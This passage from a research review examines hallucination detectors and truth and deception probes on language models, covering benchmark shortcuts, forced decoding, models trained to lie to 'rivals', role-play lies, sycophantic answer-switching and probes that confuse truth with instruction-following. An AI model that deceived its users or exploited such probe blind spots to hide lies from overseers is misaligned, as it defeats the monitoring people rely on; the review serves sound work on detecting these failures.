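Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested several detectors on HaluEval's prompted errors and on natural errors from RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. One was Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another was a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written prompt but no examples. A third, SelfCheckGPT, samples more answers to the same question and checks whether they agree with the first. These are their F1 scores:

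| Detector | HaluEval (prompted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

The choice of benchmark affects which detector looks best. The fine-tuned detector beats the judge by 17 points on HaluEval, which might persuade a company to pay for fine-tuning, but it trails the judge by 3 points on TRIVIA+.

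Some of the gap between the benchmarks comes from base rates, because F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that only about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers and 35% of TRIVIA+'s are wrong, and that the fine-tuned detector flagged about 9% of the sound answers in RAGTruth and 30% in TRIVIA+. If half the answers had been wrong and the detector had flagged wrong and sound answers at the same rates as before, its F1 would have been about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+. More than 20 points of the gap would remain. TRIVIA+ also has much longer source texts, but the detector's F1 was only 0.725 even on items with sources under 1,000 characters.

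The comparison shows that HaluEval's wrong answers are unusually easy to tell from its right ones. It doesn't test whether the detector transfers between datasets, because the team fine-tuned and tested it within each one.

The likely reason is that ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, while the right ones come from HotpotQA, an older question set with short reference answers. Any distinctive feature of ChatGPT's style, such as answering in full sentences, therefore predicts the label "wrong", and a detector can learn that feature instead of comparing answers with their sources. RAGTruth lacks this cue because the same models wrote both the right and the wrong answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a matching pattern when they plotted numerical representations of the texts. HaluEval's errors were separate from its correct answers, while the natural errors in the other two sets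 were mixed in with the correct answers.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured how well wording alone separates right answers from wrong ones. Its baseline compares the words of an answer with those of the reference answer and uses no activations. The baseline's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval and about 0.5, no better than chance, on RAGTruth. A detector wouldn't normally have the reference answer, so 0.98 overstates what wording could achieve in practice. The set-up also puts the right and wrong answers in the same prompt, which can give away the label in a way that other uses of HaluEval may not. The result shows a strong link between wording and label in HaluEval, but not that every high-scoring detector relied on it.

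None of the 22 detection methods in the *PARALLAX* study did significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, with AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.57. Natural errors are probably easier to detect than this result suggests. The study used only 500 RAGTruth items, and a fine-tuned, text-only detector from Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found 70% of the errors in the benchmark's question-answering part. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as freely generated, like RAGTruth, two kinds of supervised probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91.

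Length is a particularly simple cue. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compares 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, where the hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A rule that flagged every answer of 55 words or more would flag about three-quarters of the hallucinated answers and fewer than half of the faithful ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers also tend to be longer in a Mistral model's own outputs, as they are in HaluEval, so this pattern isn't always a by-product of construction. A detector that relies on length might therefore catch some natural errors, but it would also flag long correct answers.

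Constructed errors can also differ from natural ones in content. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of machine translation, describes an early method that corrupted good sentences and had a model rebuild them into fluent text with a different meaning. Critics of such data pointed out that real translation systems also fail in other ways, such as producing text that is repetitive or unrelated to the original. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests models on writing mathematical optimisation problems, reports that a single natural output can contain several errors that affect each other, while a constructed example usually has one. A detector trained on isolated errors has no examples of such combinations to learn from.

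### The case for constructed errors

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces the constructed benchmark HALUCHECK, argues that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different for each model and costly to annotate. When researchers insert an error, they know exactly where it is. They can also keep generating new examples, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the test items in training.

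Annotation takes substantial effort. The 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ had two rounds of training but individually were still right only about 77% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels for each item. The rarity of errors can be an even bigger obstacle. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, found too few errors to study in 468 outputs from systems at the travel company Expedia, so they had GPT-4o alter a fact in each correct sentence or add a new one.

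This gave them more control than natural errors usually allow. In one experiment, they replaced the sentences of five-sentence summaries one by one to see how scores changed as the share of false sentences rose from 0% to 100%. Edited pairs also exposed a failure in Claude 3 Haiku, which, when used as a judge, gave top marks both to a sentence stating that no changes had been made to a reservation and to an edited version stating that several had. Missing this contradiction is a serious weakness in a judge even if such errors are rare in practice, so poor results on constructed errors can be more informative than good ones.

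Jing and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a smaller fact-checking model on constructed errors improved its scores. The errors in the test were constructed too, so the improvement may not extend to natural ones.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing detectors with simple classifiers that use only surface features, and training and testing detectors on different datasets. Several defences of constructed data rely on one of these checks.

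The most detailed test comes from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries. Some entries are correct, and others have faults such as an invented paper or the wrong authors. Most of the faulty entries are altered versions of real ones. A classifier trained on eight surface features, including title length and number of authors, was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always choosing the larger class. This makes a crude shortcut unlikely, but the classifier wasn't given the words in the titles, so they could still contain one.

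Kim and colleagues also split the results by the origin of the error. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught 84.6% of the errors made by altering real entries and 89.1% of those taken from published papers, so the altered entries were a fair guide to natural errors. It caught only 65.6% of the fictional references that a model had been prompted to write. Prompted errors were therefore harder to catch than the other kinds, the opposite of the HaluEval result. The figure for published papers comes from only 46 entries, and the mix of errors differs between the groups.

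A further test used 341 citations from literature reviews that ChatGPT had written and earlier researchers had checked by hand. GPT-5.1 caught 84.6% of the faulty ones, almost the same as its 83.7% on the main benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 29.0%, down from 50.0% on the benchmark. The benchmark score was therefore a good guide only to GPT-5.1's performance on these citations, though they also cover many subjects outside machine learning. Citations may be a favourable case for constructed data, since their fixed format leaves little room for differences in style.

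*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector trained on constructed errors also finds natural ones. The detector was trained on human reviews of scientific papers into which a model had inserted errors, then run on 1,161 real reviews in which experts had found 20 errors. It found all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector also raised about 252 false alarms, so about 7% of its flags were right. Twenty errors are too few to establish perfect recall, because a detector that finds 86% of errors would still find all 20 about one time in 20. The errors presumably came mostly from human reviewers, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work on reviews written by a model.

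A detector described as transferring to real errors may still perform much worse on them. *HalluGen* (2025), a paper on image restoration, describes its detector as transferring to real failures. The detector's F1 was 0.95 and 0.76 on two types of constructed error, but 0.63 on real ones. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 and 0.77 to 0.73, so the threshold or the share of errors may explain part of the drop in F1.

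Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove the style cue by instructing a model to match the length and tone of the correct answers when it wrote wrong ones. On one conversation dataset, the average distance between correct and wrong answers was 0.256, compared with 0.362 for HaluEval's method, although the improvement was smaller on two other datasets. Their detectors also worked on wrong answers from other models, on new types of error and on other tasks. But a model had written every wrong answer in these tests on request. The results are good evidence of transfer between constructed datasets, but they do not show whether the detectors would find natural errors.

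When natural errors are scarce, a researcher can train on constructed errors and save the natural ones for testing. Even a small test set of natural errors would have exposed the weakness of CH-Wang and colleagues' restaurant probe.

### Human-written text needs checking too

Constructed datasets often use human-written text as their correct examples, but people make mistakes. The original restaurant dataset in CH-Wang and colleagues' study had missing information in up to 40% of its items, and the team still found gaps in a cleaned version. Lin and colleagues worried about errors in the human reviews they planned to alter, so they kept only those that a language model judged to be in line with the summary review for the same paper. If a human error stays in the "correct" class, a detector that finds it will be scored as giving a false positive.

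Text collected as human-written may come from a language model. Researchers often pay crowd workers, people who do small online tasks, to write summaries or answers, and the workers can have a model write them instead. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that workers used language models for 33–46% of the summaries in one task, based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise model-written text.

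*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text responses from crowd workers, 44 reported seeing responses generated by language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing. These figures count researchers, not texts, so they don't measure how much of any dataset is model-generated. Those who answered may have encountered the problem more than other researchers, and some who reported none may have missed it. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

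These researchers relied mostly on indirect signs. Of the 44, 28 mentioned a style typical of AI, 28 mentioned implausibly fast work, and only nine had workers who admitted using a tool. A suspicious style is weak evidence because some people write that way and a careful prompt can disguise a model's writing. After finding such responses, 25 researchers excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without any special treatment. Anyone who later uses data from those six may mistake model-written text for human writing.

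The record of who wrote a text can be wrong even if the verdict on its content is right. If a worker paid to insert an error asked a chatbot to do it, the dataset would contain a prompted model error labeled as a human edit. A study that compares human and model errors would then underestimate the difference between them. The date of collection is a useful first check. The reference summaries and restaurant descriptions that CH-Wang and colleagues used come from datasets published in 2015 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. For text collected more recently, a researcher needs some evidence of how the workers wrote it, such as keystroke records.

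## What a probe detects when the model did not write the text

A model can process text written by other people as well as its own, so researchers can train probes on either. They have trained many truth probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", which are easy to produce and label, in the hope of detecting false answers that a model writes itself. Whether this works depends on how the author of a text affects the model's activations and on which errors the label is meant to cover.

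### Forced decoding

When a language model generates a response, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling program picks one. The model then processes that token and computes probabilities for the next one. In forced decoding, a researcher supplies the tokens instead. Supplying text in the model's own turn of a chat is called prefilling.

Let x be the prompt, including any instructions that the user doesn't see, and let t₁, …, tᵢ be the response up to token i. The activation at token i in a given layer is

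hᵢ = f(x, t₁, …, tᵢ)

where the model's weights determine f. The author doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a model tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine, and a researcher feeds the same prompt and answer back to it a week later. The activations will be the same as before, apart from rounding. The random draw that picked each token has no separate effect, because it influences the activations only through the token it picked.

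If a model lied because of an instruction and the researcher leaves that instruction out of the prompt, x changes and so do the activations. Rounding can also matter more than one might expect. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, saw AUROC fall by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally ran a model at a different numerical precision from the one used to train the probe.

A probe must therefore give the same words in the same context the same score, whoever wrote them. Who wrote the training texts still matters, because authorship has a large effect on which texts are in the dataset that determines the probe's weights.

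### Why the author can still matter

People and models write differently, even when answering the same question. A probe trained on one-sentence statements has no training examples of a five-paragraph answer with a single wrong date, and its training does not determine how it will score such an answer.

A more specific problem is that the label may be correlated with the probability the model gives the text. Suppose that in the sentence "Patients on warfarin should … ibuprofen", a model gives "avoid" a probability of 0.90 and "take" a probability of 0.04, and a researcher uses the two words to make a true and a false training example. The surprise, −ln p, is about 0.1 for the true word and 3.2 for the false one, so a probe that only detected surprise would classify both examples correctly. But if the model gave the wrong word a probability of 0.90 on another question, the same probe would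 classify the error as true and the correct answer as false. The problem is worst when the sampling program always picks the most likely token, as it does in many evaluations, because then every token in the model's errors is the one it gave the highest probability.

A model can also read a falsehood without going through the process that would lead it to write one. It may write something false because it fails to recall a fact, defers to a user's mistaken hint or plays a role, and some of that computation happens before the false word. If a researcher supplies the false word, the earlier activations may have been leading towards the correct one. Forced decoding reproduces the process behind an error only if the model was reasonably likely to write that text in that context.

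Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that a model's activations can contain good information about the text it is reading even when its answers reflect none of it. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions to logical arguments, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single edit, and asked whether each one followed. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures left out of the probe's training.

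The difference between reading an answer and writing one is clearest at the last token of the question. Many datasets pair each question with one true and one false answer. At that token the model has not yet read either answer, so the activation is the same for both and every probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. To predict an error before it occurs, a researcher needs labels on what the model goes on to write.

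### Errors that depend on the model's knowledge

Some labels can't be assigned without reference to a model. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, divided wrong answers into HK− cases, where the model doesn't have the right answer, and HK+ cases, where it gives the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to a similar one.

The researchers had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each trivia question six times after three worked examples. They labelled a question HK− if the model got it wrong all six times. If the model got it right all six times, they asked again with a different prompt and labelled a wrong answer HK+. The new prompts ranged from a request for accurate answers to a list of three questions with wrong answers. Between 4% and 24% of the questions that a model had answered correctly six times became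 HK+ errors, depending on the model, the prompt and the source of the questions.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful answers. A fact-checker can label "Arctic fox" false without knowing who wrote it, but needs Llama's six earlier answers to label it "wrong although the model knows the answer". If a model that never says "polar bear" gave the same answer, the label would be HK−. A person's wrong answer has neither label until someone picks a model and tests whether it knows the right answer.

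Simhi and colleagues then compared two training sets for probes. The model-specific set contained HK+ errors and correct answers from the model under study. The generic set paired each question with its reference answer and with a plausible wrong answer that a Mistral model had been asked to write. When both kinds of probe were tested on model-specific data from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the generic probes did worse than the model-specific ones for all three models. When tested at the end of the question, before any answer, the generic probes performed at or below chance, while probes trained on model-specific labels at that position could predict many of the errors.

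This is good evidence against using generic labels to find HK+ errors, but weaker evidence about authorship, because the generic set differed in other ways too. Its errors were constructed, and it was built without regard to what the model knew. One of the three models studied was a Mistral model, so its generic errors came from its own model family. The generic probe still did worse, which suggests that authorship was not the main problem.

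The follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), replaced the list of wrong answers with ordinary-looking prompts, and models still made HK+ errors on 3% to 14% of the questions whose answers they had. To check the labels, the researchers used steering, adding a direction to a model's activations as Zhao and colleagues did with harmfulness and refusal. The direction was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. This supports the distinction between the two types of error, though most HK+ errors remained.

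*HACK* also reports that different models make different HK+ errors. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both models knew and divided the number of errors the models shared by the number that either made. This ratio was between 0.09 and 0.16. If two models erred independently, each on a share r of the questions, the expected ratio would be r/(2 − r), or about 0.03 for r = 5% and 0.06 for r = 12%. The models therefore share more errors than expected by chance, but a list of one model's HK+ errors does not reliably predict another's.

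### Truth probes trained on plain statements

Plain statements can work well as training data for the simpler label "false". In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and moral judgements. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the statements, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. They prefilled each statement as Llama's reply to a request such as "Please tell me a fact", so all of this text was off-policy.

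Probes trained on any one type did well on the other four. They also transferred from text that a model reads to text that it writes, doing well on most existing honesty tests, which use Llama's own responses in situations such as concealing insider trading.

The probes failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, Llama answered a multiple-choice science question. The researchers then repeated the question with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which Llama switched to that answer. The other dataset put true and false statements after a request to "pretend you're a dishonest person", and the researchers counted the true statements as lies because they broke the pretence. Llama wrote the answers in the first dataset but not the statements in the second, so authorship alone can't explain where the probes fail.

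A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a single direction does cover them, but training on plain statements didn't find it. Training the combined probe required labelled examples of each kind of lie, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes failed even on some simple statements. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this form. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they nearly always ranked false sentences as truer than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

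### Two labels that always coincide

An AUROC near 0 is odd, because a probe that had learned nothing would score 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to explain how such a score can arise. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Every trial has two labels, the true bit and the answer the task calls for.

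| | Task calls for "1" | Task calls for "0" |
|---|---|---|
| **True bit is 1** | An ally asks | A rival asks |
| **True bit is 0** | A rival asks | An ally asks |

A probe for the true bit should separate the top row from the bottom row, and a probe for the required answer should separate the left column from the right. Training data from allies alone fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the two labels are identical. The same happens with "harmful" and "refused" in a typical training set for a safety probe. Because the labels match, the two probes get the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

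Rival trials are in the other two cells, where the two labels are opposite, so a probe's AUROCs against the two labels always add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer, and a probe trained on ally and rival trials together recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the low score is not good evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the bit was stated in the prompt, so it may have been reading a stored copy. The experiment shows that the activations still contained the true bit, but not that the model used it.

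Another of Jayabahu's results shows that ordinary validation can miss large differences between probes. Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B were each 100% accurate on held-out allies, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The failure on negated sentences probably has a similar cause. A sentence like "The city of Paris is in France" is true when the city and country match, while its negation is false when they match. A probe that detected matches would therefore classify nearly all the affirmative sentences correctly and nearly all the negated ones incorrectly.

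### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

In most collections of plain statements, the true ones are also more likely, closer to what a helpful assistant would say, and more consistent with its instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a study of role-play by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), separates these properties from truth.

The researchers had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each model answered about 1,500 questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. A judge model and then one of the researchers checked that the assistant's answer was right and the character's was wrong.

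A probe could do well on this dataset by detecting the system prompt, the opening instruction that assigns the character, because every false answer follows one and no true answer does. The researchers therefore used forced decoding to build a second version, in which both the true and the false answer follow the same character's prompt. Only the answer now differs, but the model would be unlikely to write the true one in that context.

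They also wrote a dataset for each of three possible confusions. To test likelihood, they showed the model a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, with examples, so that the next wrong answer became more likely than the right one. For persona belief, the prompt assigned a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so. For compliance, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and they compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

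The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for probes trained on simple true and false statements.

| Training data | Role-play, own prompts | Role-play, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Same statements, prefilled as replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Prefilled statements and instruction-breaking answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

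Presenting the same statements as replies, and taking the activation at the end of the turn, raised the role-play score by 27 points. Format can therefore matter a great deal even when the author stays the same. Neither of the first two probes confused truth with likelihood, so the reasonable worry about surprise didn't apply to them. It did apply to some others, including a probe trained on identical true statements under honest and dishonest instructions, which scored only 0.399 on the likelihood test.

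Compliance was the more serious problem. The first probe's score of 0.070 means that it ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets higher 93% of the time. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, in the last row, avoids this because its training data include questions with an instruction to answer falsely. Each of these questions appears with both possible answers, labelled by whether they are correct, which fills the two missing cells of the table for truth and compliance. The probe's perfect scores on the three confusion tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove those confusions, so its role-play scores are better evidence. But other confusions probably remain, because on Gemma 4 a probe trained on a model's own lies passed all three tests and still scored 0.171 on the shared-prompt version of the role-play data.

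The best probe in this study was trained only on answers the researchers had prefilled, with no on-policy text, but it still separated the models' own false answers from their true ones. The models' answers were single sentences that clearly implied yes or no, much like the training statements, so longer answers could be harder to classify.

### When another author's text is enough

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues make the strongest case for sharing labelled text between models. They asked five models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers did not tell the models to make mistakes, though asking for many specific details probably encouraged errors.

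The researchers trained a detector on each model with that model's own answers, then ran it on answers from the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. They also trained a detector on Mistral-Small-24B with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's answers. An organisation that can't afford to label its own model's responses could reasonably start with labelled responses from another model.

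These results don't conflict with Simhi and colleagues' because the labels are different. Whether a court case exists doesn't depend on which model cited it, but whether an answer is "wrong although the model knows the answer" depends on the model. The experiment also swapped one model's natural errors for another's, so it tells us little about human-written or constructed text. Two features of the experiment may have made transfer look easier. The detectors included small trainable additions to the model, so they were more powerful than a linear probe. The same judge also labelled all the data, so a detector could learn the judge's labelling patterns and apply them to the next model. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

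Rathmayr and colleagues probed an "observer" model that had written none of the text. The observer processes a source, a question and a finished answer, and a linear probe uses the observer's average activations over the answer. They trained the probes on 15,090 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth. On 2,700 test responses by six models, probes on four different observers had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, far above the near-chance results Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported on the same benchmark.

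Some of that score comes from pooling models with very different error rates, because recognising an error-prone model's style helps with the ranking. Within single models, the best observer averaged 0.857. Removing one writer from the training data, along with all the prompts used in the test, lowered AUROC by only 0.003 on average. In this task the source is part of the input, so an observer can compare the answer with it without needing the writer's knowledge. CH-Wang and colleagues also used tasks with a source when they found that models of other sizes could read Llama's responses equally well.

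Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test probes on the writers' own activations, so their study can't show what those would add. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made that comparison for a different task, predicting from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. The labels always described the target model's answers, while the activations came from either that model or another. Over whole test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on the other model's activations could do well by predicting that other model's success. On the questions where the two models differed, the target's own activations were better by about 5% for factual questions, and no better for mathematics. So a model's activations contain a little information about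 its own factual errors that another model's don't, but the difference can be missed on an ordinary test set.

### What a probe trained on human-written statements can claim

Training a probe on human-written statements and testing it on held-out ones can show that the model's activations differ between true and false statements of that kind as it reads them. This finding applies only to the statement forms, layer and prompt format tested. To call the difference "truth", a researcher also needs examples that separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. These include negated sentences, true but unlikely statements, and correct answers that break an instruction.

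To claim that the probe detects the model's own false answers, the researcher has to test it on natural responses from that model, labelled by reading them. A high score would support the claim, whoever wrote the training text. A low score wouldn't show that authorship caused the failure, because none of the experiments above changes only the author. A cleaner test would collect true and false answers to each question from both people and the model, with similar lengths and formats. The researcher would train one probe on the human answers and another on the same number of model answers, then test both on new answers from the model. Matching the human and model answers on the probability the model assigns them would show whether likelihood explains any difference between the probes' scores.

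Showing that a probe needs the model's activations requires comparing it with a classifier that sees only the text. In the usual setting, where a model writes its own answers, Villuri and colleagues found that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the model's activations. It is also useful to compare the probe with one trained on another model's activations, particularly on questions where the two models differ. To test whether a probe detects errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, the test labels must also record what that model answers when asked in other ways.

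## Labels inherited from an instruction and labels from reading

A researcher who tells a model to lie can label all its answers "false" without reading any of them. These are inherited labels, which Chen and colleagues write as y = g(C), where C is the condition that produced the item. The condition may be an instruction, the model that wrote the item, the version of the prompt, or the item's place as the better or worse response in a pair. An inherited label can be right or wrong, because the term describes only how the researcher obtained it.

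### Correct labels that can't validate a judge

Suppose a model told to overstate scientific findings always does so, and its overstated answers are twice as long as its accurate ones. Every inherited label is correct, but a judge could agree with all of them just by marking down long answers. The short, blunt medical answers described earlier have the same problem.

Chen and colleagues express the problem as a quantity they call validation power:

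VP = a_hum − a_imp

a_hum is how well careful human readers agree with the labels, and a_imp is the best agreement reached by a few deliberately weak classifiers that lack the information needed for the task. If people reach a kappa of 0.90 and a classifier that only measures length reaches 0.88, VP is 0.02, and we learn almost nothing about a judge even from a very high score. If the length classifier reaches 0.20, VP is 0.70, and a judge that scores well has probably done more than measure length.

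The first step in the test is to choose whether the judge scores one response at a time or picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The weak classifiers have to use the same format as the judge, because a pair offers cues that a single response doesn't. For example, choosing the shorter response can work well in pairs even when good responses have no typical length.

The researchers then train three classifiers on the labels. One uses only length, another uses ten simple counts and rates, such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third uses short sequences of characters. None of them has access to the evidence behind a claim, so they can't check whether the claim goes beyond it. But if one of them can predict the condition C from the text, it can also predict the label, because y = g(C). The researchers use five-fold cross-validation, keep all items from one source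 document in the same fold, and take the highest kappa of the three as a_imp.

Next, the researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, retraining the classifiers and testing them on the same folds. Shuffling breaks any link between text and label, so kappa should be about 0. A clearly higher value suggests a fault in the procedure. If a_imp is no higher than the shuffled result, it could be due to chance. The control task for probes also uses random labels, but it measures how much a probe can memorise.

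Finally, the researchers estimate a_hum with a margin of error. If the human and classifier scores overlap, they report that they can't determine the value of VP from the data.

Chen and colleagues ran the classifiers on five public datasets that researchers use to validate judges, and on one dataset about overstated scientific claims whose labels they already doubted.

| Dataset | Source of the label | κ, single responses | κ, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
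|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human rating | 0.068 | – | – |
| MT-Bench | Human vote | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| Overstated claims | Role in the pair | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

With permuted labels, kappa for pairs never exceeded 0.026, so chance doesn't explain the results in the table. The classifiers recovered nearly every label on the overstated claims. Because kappa can't exceed 1, the validation power of that dataset is at most 0.007, however good the human readers are. The paper and the dataset share some authors, which makes the finding more credible because it counts against their earlier work.

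Three of the public datasets also take their labels from an item's role in a pair, but the classifiers did much worse on them, so an inherited label isn't always easy to predict. When items were compared in pairs, the most predictable public labels were MT-Bench's, which come from human votes. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that people may simply prefer answers of a certain length. Running the classifiers is therefore still necessary even when a label's source is known.

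The paper also overstates the difference between single responses and pairs. It contrasts MT-Bench's kappa of 0.30 for single responses with its accuracy of 67.4% for pairs, but these are different measures. By kappa alone, pairs are more predictable than single responses in two public datasets and less predictable in two others.

Correcting for one obvious cue can create another. RewardBench was designed to keep the better response from being the longer one, and as a result, always choosing the shorter response is right for 59.7% of its pairs. The paper doesn't measure how much such cues inflate a judge's score, because that requires a second set of labels from blinded readers, which the team has designed but not collected.

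### Wrong labels and recoverable labels

Inherited labels have two faults. A classifier can recover them without doing the task, as the overstated claims show. They can also be wrong, because a model told to lie may tell the truth and a model told to be honest may make a mistake.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 responses after the instruction "lie" and 100 after "be honest". A careful reader finds that 15 of the first group are true and 5 of the second are false.

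| Instruction | Inherited label | Responses that are false | Responses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lie" | False | 85 | 15 |
| "Be honest" | True | 5 | 95 |

The inherited labels are wrong for 20 of the 200 responses, or 10%. A perfect detector of false responses would flag 85 in the first group and 5 in the second. It would agree with the labels on 85 + 95 = 180 responses, so its measured accuracy would be 90%. The researcher would count the 20 labeling errors as 15 misses and 5 false alarms by the detector.

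A perfect detector would score 90% on these labels. A detector that picked up the instruction and ignored the answer would score 100%, despite being wrong about 20 responses, so a researcher who compared the two scores would choose the worse detector. Any detector that scores above 90% must be repeating some of the labels' errors.

Jayabahu gives a general formula for the share of inherited labels that are right, when the two instructions are equally common:

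½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d is the rate of lying under each instruction. In the example this is ½[(1 − 0.05) + 0.85] = 0.90. Real models can be about as unreliable as this. In the game with allies and rivals, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on only 79.7% of trials when told to deceive them, and Qwen2.5-14B on 93.7%. Both nearly always told allies the truth. Labels inherited from the speaker's role would therefore be right about 90% of the time for Gemma and 97% for Qwen.

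It's better to read all 200 responses and correct the labels of the 20 that don't match their instruction than to throw those 20 out. The remaining 180 labels would all be correct, but every false response would follow "lie" and every true response would follow "be honest". A detector of falsehood and a detector of the instruction would then both score 100%, and the researcher couldn't tell them apart. If the 20 are kept and relabeled, the detector of falsehood scores 100% and the detector of the instruction scores 90%. On the 20 alone, the scores are 100% and 0%, so these responses are the most useful in the dataset for telling the two detectors apart.

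Another of Jayabahu's experiments suggests that probes do detect instructions. Probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions could still do so when the response stated no value for the secret bit, and so could not be a lie. When the model had been told to deceive, the same kind of probe was poor at identifying which responses to rivals were lies. Only two test sets had at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers, and the AUROCs on them were 0.607 and 0.080. That is too little data for a precise estimate, but such different results suggest that the probe is not a reliable lie detector.

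### Deception probes trained on inherited labels

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B on two simple datasets and tested them in more realistic situations.

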